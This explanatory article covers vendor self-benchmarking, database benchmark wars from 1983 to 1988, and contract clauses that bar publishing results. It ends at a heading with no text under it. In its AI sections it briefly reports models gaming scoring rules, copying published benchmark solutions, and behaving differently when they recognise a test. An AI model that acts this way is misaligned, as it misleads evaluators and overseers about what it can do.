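# Vendor benchmarks, publication bans and independent evaluation, from databases to frontier AI models

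## What a vendor's performance claim is, and why buyers doubt it

A performance claim is a company's statement about how well its product works, such as how many transactions a database handles in a second or what share of a set of programming problems an AI model solves. In computing, such claims usually rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, with rules for running and scoring them. Vendors often run the benchmark on their own products and publish the results, which is called self-benchmarking. Database companies fought over these results in the 1980s, and some wrote contracts that forbid customers to publish their own measurements. AI developers now release models with tables of self-measured scores.

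Halden, a company invented for this example, sells software that answers customers' emails for online shops. On its website, Halden claims that the software "resolves 90% of customer requests". It bases this claim on a test in which it ran the software on 200 old emails from a shoe shop and counted 180 as resolved.

### What goes into a score

Halden's benchmark has four parts. The tasks are the 200 emails. The system under test is one version of the product, perhaps not the cheap version that most shops buy. The configuration is everything Halden can set before a run, such as whether the software may look up orders in the shop's records and how many attempts it gets at each email. The scoring rule is that an email counts as resolved if the customer does not write again within a week.

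Changing any one of these changes the 90% too. Without the order records, the software cannot tell anyone where a parcel is. The scoring rule counts customers who give up in disgust as successes, because they don't write again either. A human judge reading the replies might pass 150 of them instead of 180. The 90% therefore describes the whole combination, and treating it as a property of the software alone is a very common mistake.

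*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) distinguishes scoring, which assigns credit, from verification, which supplies evidence that the system earned the credit in the way the claim implies. Halden's software might score very well if it learned to reply "your case is now closed", even when it hadn't resolved the case.

Scoring rules go wrong in serious benchmarks as well. SWE-Bench Pro gives AI systems written instructions for changing real open-source programs, then checks their code with hidden tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks for a revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and repaired or removed 480 of them. One instruction led systems to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the hidden test accepted only "Sample". Every system they had run on the old version failed that task. After a one-line correction to the instruction, all five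 systems they tried solved it.

### Why the seller knows more than the buyer

Halden's engineers have watched their product fail thousands of times, while a shop owner has seen only a website. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to show what this kind of gap in knowledge can do to a market. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value every car at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has quality 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. At any other price, too, the cars on offer are worth on average at most three quarters of what buyers would pay, so nobody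 in the model trades.

Sellers can overcome buyers' doubt if they have a credible way to show quality. Autor (2004), in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, illustrates this with paintings worth between nothing and $100,000 to their owners and 50% more to buyers. If a free and trustworthy appraisal exists, owners of the best paintings will use it. Once the top quarter have been appraised, buyers who expect average quality among the rest will pay at most $56,250 for an unappraised painting, down from $75,000. That gives owners of the best remaining paintings a reason to get an appraisal, and the process repeats until only the owner of a worthless painting has nothing to gain from one. Buyers can therefore infer low quality from the lack of an appraisal. If appraisals cost money, the process stops earlier, but a missing appraisal still signals lower quality.

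A benchmark result is an attempt at such an appraisal, but Halden is appraising its own product. Software differs somewhat from a used car, because a shop can try the product for a month and a vendor that wants repeat business has a reputation to protect. Akerlof lists brand names and guarantees among the institutions that counteract the effects of buyers' uncertainty about quality. But a proper trial takes time and skill, and the damage from a bad choice may show up only after the shop has rebuilt its work around the product.

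### Four places where a self-measured result can mislead

Halden can mislead a shop owner without giving any false numbers, through its choice of test and set-up, which runs it reports, and how it words the claim.

The choice of test can change the result. Halden has years of old emails and chose to test on those from March, which were mostly about password resets. December's emails, which were about lost parcels or came from angry parents, would have been an equally genuine test. The choice of test also affects comparisons between products. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "benchmark lottery", in which small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially alter how methods rank.

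If Halden's developers had trained the software on the March emails, its score would partly measure memory. This problem is called contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is a persistent concern with AI models because developers train them on enormous quantities of text, and outsiders often cannot tell how much of that text overlaps with a public benchmark. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. But readers must then trust that the questions are good.

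A vendor can also favour its own product in how it sets up the test. Halden can give its product the order records and three attempts at each email, then run a rival's product with its default settings. The set-up can also inflate a system's score unintentionally. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model with internet access had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

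Buyers probably underrate how much a vendor can raise its score by reporting only the best run, because none of the runs is faked. Suppose that Halden's software has an 85% chance of resolving each email, independently of the others. Scores over 200 emails will then scatter around 85% with a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The best of five runs will average about 88%, and the best of twenty about 90%, which is the number on the website.

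Scores on small real tests vary at least this much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports two runs of one Anthropic model on the same 15 retail tasks from *τ*-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. With identical settings, the model solved 11 tasks (73%) in the first run and 13 (87%) in the second. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a smaller spread. Epoch, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with a single implementation varied over a similar range.

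The wording of a claim can also be broader than the result. Halden measured emails to one shoe shop in one month but wrote "customer requests". Advertising that claims more than its result supports is called benchmarketing. Academic benchmarks invite similar overstatement because they tend to test something narrow under a grand name, such as "reasoning" or "understanding". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had either a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition at all.

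These are reasons to doubt a vendor's claim, but they don't show that it is false. Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own runs. Most matched closely, and systematic overstatement looked rare. This is good evidence about GPQA scores but weaker evidence about other performance claims, because a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key leaves a vendor little to adjust.

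### Repeating, checking and testing independently

People use "verified" for at least three different things that an outsider might do about Halden's 90%.

An outsider can repeat the test using Halden's emails, settings and scoring code. The ACM, the main professional society for computing, calls a result "reproduced" when a different team gets it with the same set-up, and "replicated" when a different team gets it after building its own set-up. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words, so older computing papers use them the other way round. Repeating the test would expose the lucky run, since a second team would most likely get about 85%, but not the choice of March, because that team would also be using the March emails.

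Checking means inspecting the vendor's own run. An outsider reads Halden's logs, counts the runs, and compares the tested version with the one on sale. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or results is true. A checker with full access can find the nineteen runs that Halden left out, which someone repeating the test from public files would miss, but the checker is still assessing Halden's own test.

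Independent testing is the only kind in which an outsider designs the run, chooses the emails and settings, and decides what to publish. Independence depends more on who controls the test than on who employs the tester. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, work by an outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as the provider's own assessment. If a consultant tests what Halden asks for and Halden can withhold the report, the result is not independent. However, an outsider may set the product up badly, so Halden will sometimes be right to complain that "you ran it wrong."

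### Models, harnesses and APIs

That complaint is especially strong for frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. A language model is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. Most customers never have a copy of the model. They send text to the vendor's computers and get text back through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another.

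A model needs a harness to repair a program or issue a refund. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, retries and scoring code that a tester uses to test the model. The harness sends the model a task, the model replies with, say, a command to run, and the harness runs the command and sends back the output. This may repeat for hundreds of rounds, and when the record grows too long for the model to process, the harness selects what to drop. One harness that Dan and colleagues used stops any command after 30 seconds, while two others set no such limit, so the same model may receive the result of a slow test in one harness but not in another.

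Researchers disagree about how much the harness affects scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that it often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar strength. Their best example is Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, which scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. These figures come from a public leaderboard, but in a controlled study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) changed only the harness and moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

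By contrast, Dan and colleagues tested three newer models with three harnesses each on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, and the gaps between the best and worst harness were 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points. Two of those models solved about 96% of the tasks or more, which left little room for a harness to improve the score, so the small gaps may not carry over to harder tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that how much the harness matters depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 means that different harnesses rank the models alike, its estimates run from 0.15 for one benchmark to 0.85 for another, with wide uncertainty around the lower figure. A buyer therefore cannot correct a vendor's score by a standard amount and has to know which harness produced it.

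The API also affects scores. Epoch AI found that some companies serving the same openly available model cut its answers short or returned empty ones, which lowered its score. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on *τ*-bench differed by 23 percentage points between its own API and a commonly used alternative format.

### Claims that a model can, and claims that it will not

So far Halden has made a capability claim, which is that its software can do something. If its website also said that the software "never reveals one customer's address to another", that would be a safety claim. Evidence supports the two kinds of claim differently.

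No number of clean tests can prove that a system will never do something, whereas a few real successes are strong evidence that it can. If Halden runs 200 test emails and sees no leaks, the true leak rate could still be 1.5%, since at that rate about one in twenty runs of 200 would show no leaks. A service that answers 10,000 emails a day would then leak 150 addresses daily. Even that calculation assumes that the test emails resemble real ones, and somebody trying to extract an address will write a different kind of email.

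The vendor's incentives can also reverse when the claim is about safety. Halden wants the best harness it can build for a capability claim. But some safety claims are that a model can't do something dangerous, and a poor harness produces the result the vendor wants. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation (the work of getting a model to show what it can do) leads testers to underestimate a model's abilities. It also describes a problem that databases don't have. A model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

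AI already has outside testers, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on a web forum, points out that the benchmark numbers people cite most often come from elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Vendors in some older industries eventually published numbers that sceptical buyers, and even competitors, accepted. The question is what made those numbers believable, and whether the same thing is available for AI.

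## How database vendors measured themselves, 1983 to 1988

Database companies faced these problems decades before AI developers did. A database is a program that stores records and finds or changes them on request. In the early 1980s, several firms were selling relational databases, which keep records in tables, but buyers had no standard benchmark for comparing them. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin noticed this in 1981, when they were finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to know how fast it was.

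### The Wisconsin benchmark

Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill wrote their own test and ran it on DIRECT and several other systems. *Benchmarking Database Systems* (1983) published the timings under the products' real names, among them Oracle, the IDM 500 (a special-purpose database computer) and the commercial version of Ingres.

The Wisconsin benchmark used made-up data because real company records are awkward for testing. A tester who wants a query that fetches exactly 10% of the rows may find that no such query exists in real data. The Wisconsin tables held up to 10,000 rows of numbers and text, with columns named after the range of their values. The column "four" contains only 0, 1, 2 and 3, equally often, so a request for the rows where "four" equals 2 returns a quarter of the table.

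The standard version has 32 queries, which select rows, remove duplicates, combine tables, compute minimums and totals, and change single rows. Most have variants with different indexes, lookup structures that can let the database avoid reading a whole table. The researchers first used a table of 2,000 rows, but it fitted in memory, so they learned little about real use, where a database must keep fetching data from disk. They then moved to tables of 10,000 rows and alternated between two of them, so that one query left almost nothing useful in memory for the next.

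Selecting 100 rows from 10,000 without an index took Oracle 194 seconds and commercial Ingres 38. The gap was far wider for a join, which matches the rows of one table with the rows of another. Without indexes, Oracle and the IDM 500 each took more than five hours for a join that commercial Ingres finished in about two minutes. Oracle and the IDM 500 could only compare every row of one table with every row of the other, up to 100 million pairs. Ingres could sort both tables and then read through them side by side.

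The researchers had meant to give each product up to a megabyte of memory for holding data, but Oracle would not run reliably with that much, so they cut its share to about 50 kilobytes. This gave Oracle some grounds for saying that they ran its product wrong. But memory probably doesn't explain Oracle's times, because commercial Ingres performed virtually the same when they gave it a similarly small share. DeWitt says in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that his department's chairman still received repeated complaints from one vendor's chief executive.

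DeWitt thinks the benchmark succeeded mainly because it named the products, and that vendors would otherwise have had no reason to react. They published new numbers with every release, which forced their rivals to publish too, in what he calls "benchmark wars". Two follow-up benchmarks, designed for many simultaneous users, give his view some support. Each was published with results for only one system, and vendors ignored both. DeWitt also suggests that those two failed because they didn't reduce a system to one number, but the original benchmark hadn't either.

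DeWitt believes that customers clearly gained from the benchmark wars, because vendors had to fix the weaknesses that the benchmark exposed and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. He is judging his own work, but the claim is plausible, since the five-hour join came from a missing join method, which a vendor could add.

The Wisconsin benchmark's worst flaw was that it ran one query at a time for one user. Banks were buying databases so that thousands of people could change records at once, and the benchmark did not measure performance under that load.

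### DebitCredit and the abuse behind each rule

*A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* (Anon, 1985) proposed the best-known alternative. "Anon" was Jim Gray, who worked for the computer maker Tandem, and about two dozen contributors from vendors, universities and customers. DeWitt and Levine recall in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that Gray had seen the row over the Wisconsin paper and wanted to protect the contributors who had supplied results. He also thought the byline was funny, and arranged for the trade magazine *Datamation* to print a short version on April Fools' Day.

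Gray's main test, DebitCredit, imitates a deposit or withdrawal at a bank:

1. The system reads a 100-byte message from a teller's terminal.
2. It changes the balance in the customer's account record.
3. It adds a line to a history file that covers 90 days.
4. It updates the records of the teller and the branch.
5. It sends a 200-byte reply to the terminal.
6. It commits the transaction, which makes all the changes permanent together, so that a crash cannot leave half a deposit in the books.

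The score is the number of these transactions that the system completes per second (tps). The benchmark was based on a real bank that in 1973 wanted to connect 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts and to handle 100 tps at peak. One bidder asked for $5 million and another for $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 per tps.

A vendor could raise its tps figure in several ways that would not help a bank. For example, it could let requests pile up and process them in batches, which is more efficient but keeps customers waiting at the counter. Under DebitCredit, a rate therefore counts only if 95% of transactions get a response in under a second.

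The vendor could also shrink the bank. Ten million account records of 100 bytes each took up a gigabyte, and computers of the time typically had 2 to 4 megabytes of main memory, so the system had to go to disk for nearly every account. With only 10,000 accounts, everything would fit in memory. Gray's scaling rule tied the size of the bank to the claimed speed. A claim of 100 tps required the full 1,000 branches, 10,000 tellers and 10 million accounts, a claim of 10 tps required a tenth of each, and a claim of 1,000 tps required ten times as many. This let slower products take part and made the test harder as machines improved.

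The number of tellers scaled with throughput because each teller waited an average of 100 seconds between transactions, so 10,000 tellers produced 100 transactions per second. Their messages had to arrive over a network, so a vendor could not measure the database alone and present the result as the speed of a whole system. Another rule sent 15% of transactions to an account at a different branch. Without it, a vendor could have split the bank among computers that never had to coordinate.

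Finally, a vendor could report a higher speed by using a bigger machine, or advertise the speed of an expensive system beside the price of only part of it. DebitCredit requires vendors to report the price of all machine-room hardware and software, plus five years of maintenance, divided by transactions per second (tps). Anon divides this figure by the number of seconds in five years to get a price per transaction, so $40,000 per tps becomes roughly 0.02 cents per transaction. The price excludes terminals, communication lines and staff, and Gray estimates that it covers only about a fifth of what a system costs its owner. DeWitt and Levine add that vendors could still manipulate the price through discounts.

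### The anonymous results of 1985

Gray published results for five real systems under invented names. Multiplying each system's speed in transactions per second (tps) by its price per tps gives its total price.

| System | Speed (tps) | Price per tps | Price of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mean | 400 | $40,000 | $16 million |
| Fast | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Good | 50 | $80,000 | $4 million |
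| Common | 15 | $150,000 | $2.25 million |
| Funny | 1 | $400,000 | $0.4 million |

Lean and Mean cost about 2.7 times as much as Fast but had four times the throughput, so each transaction cost a third less. Much of the difference between systems came from the software. Funny executed a million machine instructions to record one deposit, while Lean and Mean executed 20,000.

The winner had drawbacks that its score did not reflect. Anon estimated that an expert would need six months to get DebitCredit working on the "leanest-meanest" system, presumably the winner, and added that the system did not log transactions. DebitCredit's rules require a log so that a bank can recover its records after a failure.

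Gray left the vendors' names, which DeWitt considered essential, out of his table, but it still started a new round of competition. Every vendor could recognise its own row, and DeWitt and Levine think customers probably could too.

All these figures came from vendors testing their own systems. Customers typically reported three to five times the cost and a small fraction of the speed. Gray and his co-authors suspected that vendors tuned their systems perfectly for the test, while customers were still trying to get theirs to work. DeWitt and Levine mention that vendors may also have tested special versions of their products. In 1991 Gray wrote that a salesperson's number is "a guarantee that the product will never exceed the quoted performance". Such a ceiling is still of some use to buyers, since a bank that needs 100 tps can rule out a product whose vendor claims 50.

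### TP1 and other shortened tests

From 1985 to 1988 vendors advertised results from DebitCredit and from a less strict variant called TP1, a name IBM had used internally for the bank transaction. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes the TP1 of the 1980s as a version without the network or the users. The computer no longer had to exchange messages with thousands of terminals, so it had more capacity for updating records, and its tps figure rose.

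Vendors also cut requirements from DebitCredit itself. Even Tandem, Gray's employer, used only a tenth of the prescribed terminals in 1987, as disclosed in the auditor's report in its *NonStop SQL Benchmark Workbook* (1987).

Such changes made even simple disagreements hard to settle. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) published externally audited results of 5.0 and 7.3 tps for two IBM machines, Tech Monitor reported. A consultant hired by IBM repeated the tests and got 17.1 and 22.1. DEC objected that IBM had simulated 10 terminals for each tps, where DEC had used 100. IBM reran the tests with 100 and got 15.8 and 20.8. The number of terminals therefore explained only about a tenth of the gap. DEC had still not published its promised account of how it got the original figures, so outsiders could not tell which company had run the test properly. This version of events comes from an IBM manager.

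Oracle may have set one of its July 1988 records with a database that was too small. Tech Monitor (1988) reported that Oracle had reached 265 tps on an Amdahl mainframe with TP1, beating Tandem's 241, and 49 tps on a smaller DEC machine. Oracle explained how others could manipulate such results, for instance through database size or the way they measured response times. It said that its own tests had used a "fully scaled" database of five million rows and that consultants had audited its response times. Under the 1985 DebitCredit rule, five million accounts are enough for 50 tps, which covers the DEC result, but 265 tps would need 26.5 million. If Oracle used the same database for the mainframe record, it was less than a fifth of the required size.

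That November, Oracle advertised the record in Datamation (1988), the magazine that had printed Gray's article. Oracle said the 265 tps came from "industry standard benchmarks" but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether Oracle and Tandem had run the same test. Oracle also did not mention in the advertisement that the two systems cost almost the same per tps, $47,000 for its own and $48,000 for Tandem's by Tech Monitor's figures.

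Gray's article had explained how to run DebitCredit, but nobody had the job of rejecting a bad result. Any vendor could change the test and keep the name, and none had to publish enough detail for a reader to notice. A vendor that followed the rules had to pay for disks to hold millions of accounts and equipment to simulate thousands of terminals, and then got a lower score than a rival that had skipped both. Buyers saw only the scores, so the honest vendor got no reward for running the test properly, like the seller of a good used car in Akerlof's market. Customers couldn't easily correct the record either, because most database vendors had responded to the Wisconsin results by restricting benchmarking in their contracts.

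IBM prevented altered versions of its own benchmark, RAMP-C, by refusing to publish the detailed specification. Competitors therefore couldn't run the test, which made it useless for comparing their products with IBM's.

Shanley writes that DebitCredit was no better at curbing bad benchmarking than Prohibition was at curbing drinking. Shanley was writing for the Transaction Processing Performance Council, which eight companies founded in August 1988 to bring order to these tests, and so had some reason to portray the earlier years as lawless. But the trade press complained about the same confusion at the time.

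### The cost of a single number

Gray's article included two tests besides DebitCredit. One sorted a million records, and the other measured how fast an ordinary customer's program could read and update a file. Sorting times ranged from ten minutes to ten hours, so that test would have helped buyers compare systems. Vendors dropped these two tests almost at once, according to DeWitt and Levine, because marketing departments found a single tps rating easier to sell, much like a car's miles per gallon.

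DeWitt complained that this "one magic number" did not measure performance on any work unlike the bank transaction. A deposit specifies the exact account, teller and branch to update, so the database has little to work out, and DebitCredit cannot detect whether a product has a query optimizer, the component that chooses how to run a query. A database needs one to answer a question such as which branches lost the most young customers last year, which may require joining several large tables. A poor method can take hours where a good one takes minutes, as the Wisconsin joins had shown.

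The number did push vendors to make real improvements. Sybase introduced stored procedures, which let the whole bank transaction run inside the database with one exchange of messages instead of four, and it kept a significant lead until competitors added them too. But DeWitt and Levine argue that the focus on DebitCredit's successors into the mid-1990s let the main vendors neglect complex queries. They saw essentially no progress in query optimization in those years, and Teradata, which specialised in complex queries, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses.

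DeWitt had a stake in the question, since DebitCredit had displaced his benchmark. Monash Research's *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009) leaves open whether the benchmarks caused the neglect as directly as he believes. Banks and shops were paying for fast transactions, so vendors might have put most of their effort there anyway. Monash agrees with him about the outcome. By the early 2000s the mainstream databases were fast enough at transactions for almost every user, but in 2008 most still needed to improve a great deal at analytical work.

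## Contract clauses that bar publishing benchmark results

Database vendors responded to the Wisconsin benchmark with faster products and new benchmark results of their own, but most also added publication bans to their contracts. A publication ban forbids customers to publish benchmark results, or to run benchmarks at all, without the vendor's consent. People in the software business usually call it a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, one of the three researchers who had timed Oracle's five-hour join.

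### Where the clause came from

According to the usual story, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, tried to get DeWitt fired and, when that failed, wrote a ban on publishing benchmark results into Oracle's contracts.

DeWitt is the source for the first half. In his 1993 chapter on the benchmark, he did not name the chief executive who had complained to the chairman of DeWitt's department. Nine years later, in an interview with Dyck (2002), *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, he named Ellison and recalled the demand as "You have to fire this guy." The university kept DeWitt. According to the software company Cube, Michael Stonebraker, one of the creators of Ingres, also called DeWitt to complain, even though commercial Ingres had been much faster than Oracle.

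There is less evidence that other vendors copied the clause. DeWitt, who was well placed to notice, told Dyck that "everybody soon inserted this clause", though IBM still had not done so in 2002. Whether Ellison personally ordered the first clause is less certain. *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, a post by Olsson and Xin for the database company Databricks, repeats the claim and quotes Wikipedia for it. In *Specifically Regulating Standardized Contracting*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell reports as rumour that Oracle punished the department by refusing to hire its graduates. He also reports the attempted firing as rumour, though DeWitt himself has vouched for it.

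### What the clauses forbid

The most familiar kind of clause requires consent before publication. Under Oracle's terms, as Cube recorded them in June 2022, customers could not "disclose results of any Program benchmark tests without Oracle's prior written consent". Microsoft had a very similar term for its SQL Server database. A customer under such a clause can test as much as it likes and use the results for its own purchase, but without consent it cannot publish them, so the next buyer has to run its own tests. InfluxDB Cloud's customers agreed not to publish any test results, and the term did not mention consent.

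Other vendors forbid the test itself. Salesforce's customer agreement, updated on 1 June 2026, forbids using its services for "monitoring their availability, performance or functionality, or for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes" (Salesforce, 2026). Read literally, this would bar a customer from logging how often the service goes down. In 2022, Elastic had almost the same wording for Elastic Cloud, the version of its search software that it hosts. Cube lists Elasticsearch, the version that customers can install themselves, as software that users may benchmark. Customers could therefore have different rights to measure much the same software, depending on who hosts it.

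Some terms target competitors. Salesforce bars direct competitors from using its services without written consent, and in 2022 Google Cloud barred customers from testing its services on behalf of another very large cloud company without Google's consent. These bans are the easiest to defend because competitors have an obvious motive to make the product look bad, but competitors also have the strongest motive to look for real weaknesses and often have the skill to find them. If IBM had enforced such a term in the 1980s, DEC could not have published its disputed figures for IBM's machines, and IBM would not have had to answer them.

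A more permissive kind of clause allows publication if others can repeat the test. *Vendor Truth Serum*, a Georgetown University poster by Klass and Burger, praises Microsoft's terms for a component of .NET, its platform for building and running programs. Testers may publish if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test, give the dates and exact versions, and follow the available guidance on tuning. They can post all this on a public website and don't need Microsoft's approval.

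Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires anyone who benchmarks its services to supply the information needed to repeat the test and to agree that AWS "may perform and disclose the results of Benchmarks of your products or services". That permission applies even if the tester's own contracts forbid benchmarks, and even if the tester never publishes anything. It doesn't affect a university laboratory with nothing to sell, but a database company that bans benchmarks of its own product can't enforce that ban against AWS once it has tested an AWS service.

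A reciprocal clause can still restrict publication. Google Cloud's 2022 terms required testers to hand over the details of their test, let Google test their products in return, and get Google's consent to publish.

### The vendors' defence

Vendors argue that publication bans protect buyers from bad tests. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), an article by three lawyers, sets out the argument that a reviewer who has to ask first will get the latest version and the right documentation, so the review will be more accurate. Vendors also argue that the ban stops competitors from spreading misleading figures. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, defended its ban on similar grounds when New York sued over it. Its lawyer Kent Roberts told eWeek that the company had seen benchmark results for old versions of its products, and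 called the clause "a communications tool".

A vendor can deal with old versions and bad settings without a veto over publication, although bad tests do happen and can cost it sales before it has a chance to explain. Microsoft's .NET terms cover both problems. When the state began asking questions in 2001, Network Associates itself adopted a notice for new products that told testers to check with the company that they had the current version, and warned that older versions might perform differently. If the aim was communication, the notice served it as well as a veto did.

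A veto also lets the vendor choose which results the public sees. Wheeler (2017), in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, argues that vendors tend to approve tests with no bad results, and that they can pay for a flattering study knowing that nobody may publish a contrary one. This is much like Halden publishing the best of its twenty runs, except that the vendor picks from other people's runs. Wheeler advocates open-source software, whose licences cannot contain such bans, so he is not neutral, but his point about selection holds for any vendor with a veto, however honest its engineers are.

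Wheeler also explains that the clause spreads because one vendor's ban puts its competitors at a disadvantage, since customers can publicly criticise their products but not the first vendor's. He has some sympathy for companies that adopt a ban for this reason. This is bad for buyers. A missing appraisal was a warning sign for Autor's paintings, but if every vendor in a market bans publication, buyers can infer very little about a product from its lack of independent results.

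### Research on unnamed products

Database researchers still need to compare their ideas with commercial products, so they often hide the products' names. Olsson and Xin write that publication bans are a primary reason research papers use labels such as "DBMS-X" for the systems they compare, and why many benchmarks are never published. Such a paper can show that a new technique beats an existing product, but a company choosing a database can't use the result, and outsiders can't check whether the researchers set the product up properly.

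*More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), called the bans "a major impediment to database research". Several researchers had considered challenging them in court, but none had done so. The size of their effect on research is uncertain because nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to start.

The same thing happens with security tools such as static analysis tools, which search a program's code for flaws without running it. Developers need to know which kinds of flaw each tool finds so that they can choose a combination that covers most of them. Wheeler cites a 2018 NIST report on a trial of such tools, which lists the tools by name but gives their performance results under the labels "Tool A", "Tool B" and so on.

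Publication bans also stopped the US Department of Homeland Security's SWAMP project from telling developers what each tool covered, according to Klass, a law professor, and Burger, a computer scientist. They reviewed contracts, court cases and the government's purchasing rules to see how public bodies might share such results anyway, and concluded that "a contract is a contract, even if it is a bad contract".

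Anonymous results can still put pressure on vendors, as Gray's 1985 table did. The vendors in that table could recognise their own rows, but a developer who has to choose between Tool A and Tool B can't tell which products they are.

### American law on publication bans

Magazines have long tested cars and loudspeakers without asking the makers' permission. When the loudspeaker company Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a review, the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a company in such a case must prove "actual malice", meaning that the reviewer knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Wheeler points out that this gives software testers little protection. Using software, unlike using a loudspeaker, requires a licence, and a vendor can sue for breach of the licence even if every published number is correct.

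The best-known case about a publication ban began in 1999, when the online magazine *Network World Fusion* compared six firewalls, which are products that block unwanted network traffic. The magazine had apparently asked Network Associates for permission to review its firewall, Gauntlet, and been refused, but it tested Gauntlet anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and the company protested, quoting its publication ban. Network Associates later told New York's attorney general that it had never withheld consent for a review and had never enforced the clause.

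The attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued and won in *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.* (2003). The outcome depended on where the company had put the ban. On its disks and download page, the company told customers to read the licence agreement, then listed "other rules and regulations" that required its consent to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews. The licence agreement contained no such restriction and was, by its own terms, the entire agreement. Judge Marilyn Shafer reasoned that customers who read both texts could conclude that the ban came from an outside authority, such as a law. The wording was therefore deceptive under New York law, which does not require proof that anybody was deceived.

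Shafer permanently barred Network Associates from selling software with that wording, and ordered it to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before using any other language restricting the publication of tests. Spitzer had also asked for a penalty of 50 cents per violation, but Shafer put off setting the amount until the company had counted the copies.

Commentators disagreed about how far the ruling went. The Princeton post interpreted it as making the ban unenforceable, but noted that Shafer had not explained why. The lawyers writing for FindLaw thought that Shafer had objected only to the deceptive presentation and had not declared such bans unenforceable in general. Their reading is better, because a duty to give notice of new restrictions would make little sense if every restriction were void. They advised vendors to make all their documents consistent, which a vendor could do by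 moving the ban into the licence agreement. CRN's *Judge: Drop Speech Ban* reported that observers expected little effect on the industry, where many vendors used similar language.

In *Clicking Away Your Speech Rights*, Belmas and Larson (2007) proposed a test for the bans themselves, which they call "gagwrap" clauses. Courts had generally enforced software licences but had not settled whether these clauses were enforceable. The test draws on contract law and the constitutional protection of speech. It would treat gagwrap clauses as suspect because they conflict with public policy, but leave many other agreements not to speak in force. Under an approach like this, Network Associates could not have solved its problem by moving the ban to a different document.

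A 2002 amendment to UCITA, a model law for software contracts, made terms unenforceable if they stopped end users from lawfully discussing generally available software. But by early 2003 only Maryland and Virginia had adopted UCITA, and according to the FindLaw article, a magazine reviewer might not count as an end user.

In 2016 Congress passed a broader law, the Consumer Review Fairness Act, which voids any term in a form contract that restricts an individual customer's right to publish a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of what the customer bought. A benchmark result looks very much like a performance assessment. The difficulty is that the Act defines a form contract as one "imposed on an individual" who had no meaningful chance to negotiate its standard terms.

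If Halden's contracts banned benchmarks, a shop owner who had personally clicked "accept" on the standard terms would have a good argument under the Act that the ban was void, but a supermarket chain whose lawyers had negotiated its contract would probably have none. Mitchell reads the law this way, and adds that nearly all large business software deals are negotiated. He is unsure about a company that accepts standard terms without negotiating, since the word "individual" might exclude all contracts between businesses. Wheeler guesses that the Act leaves many or all DeWitt clauses enforceable, and he would like Congress to pass a similar law that covers them explicitly.

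Practising lawyers also disagreed. Jeremy Aber, who represents software makers, argued in TechTarget's *NSS Labs-Cisco spat raises licensing restriction enforceability* that no court decision had found such a ban unenforceable, so lawyers would keep putting it into contracts when clients asked. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, saw good reasons why a vendor would lose, including the 2016 Act. Both agreed that the law was unsettled. This uncertainty helps vendors, because a researcher with no legal budget has to consider the cost of a lawsuit even if the vendor would probably lose.

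### NSS Labs, CrowdStrike and Cisco
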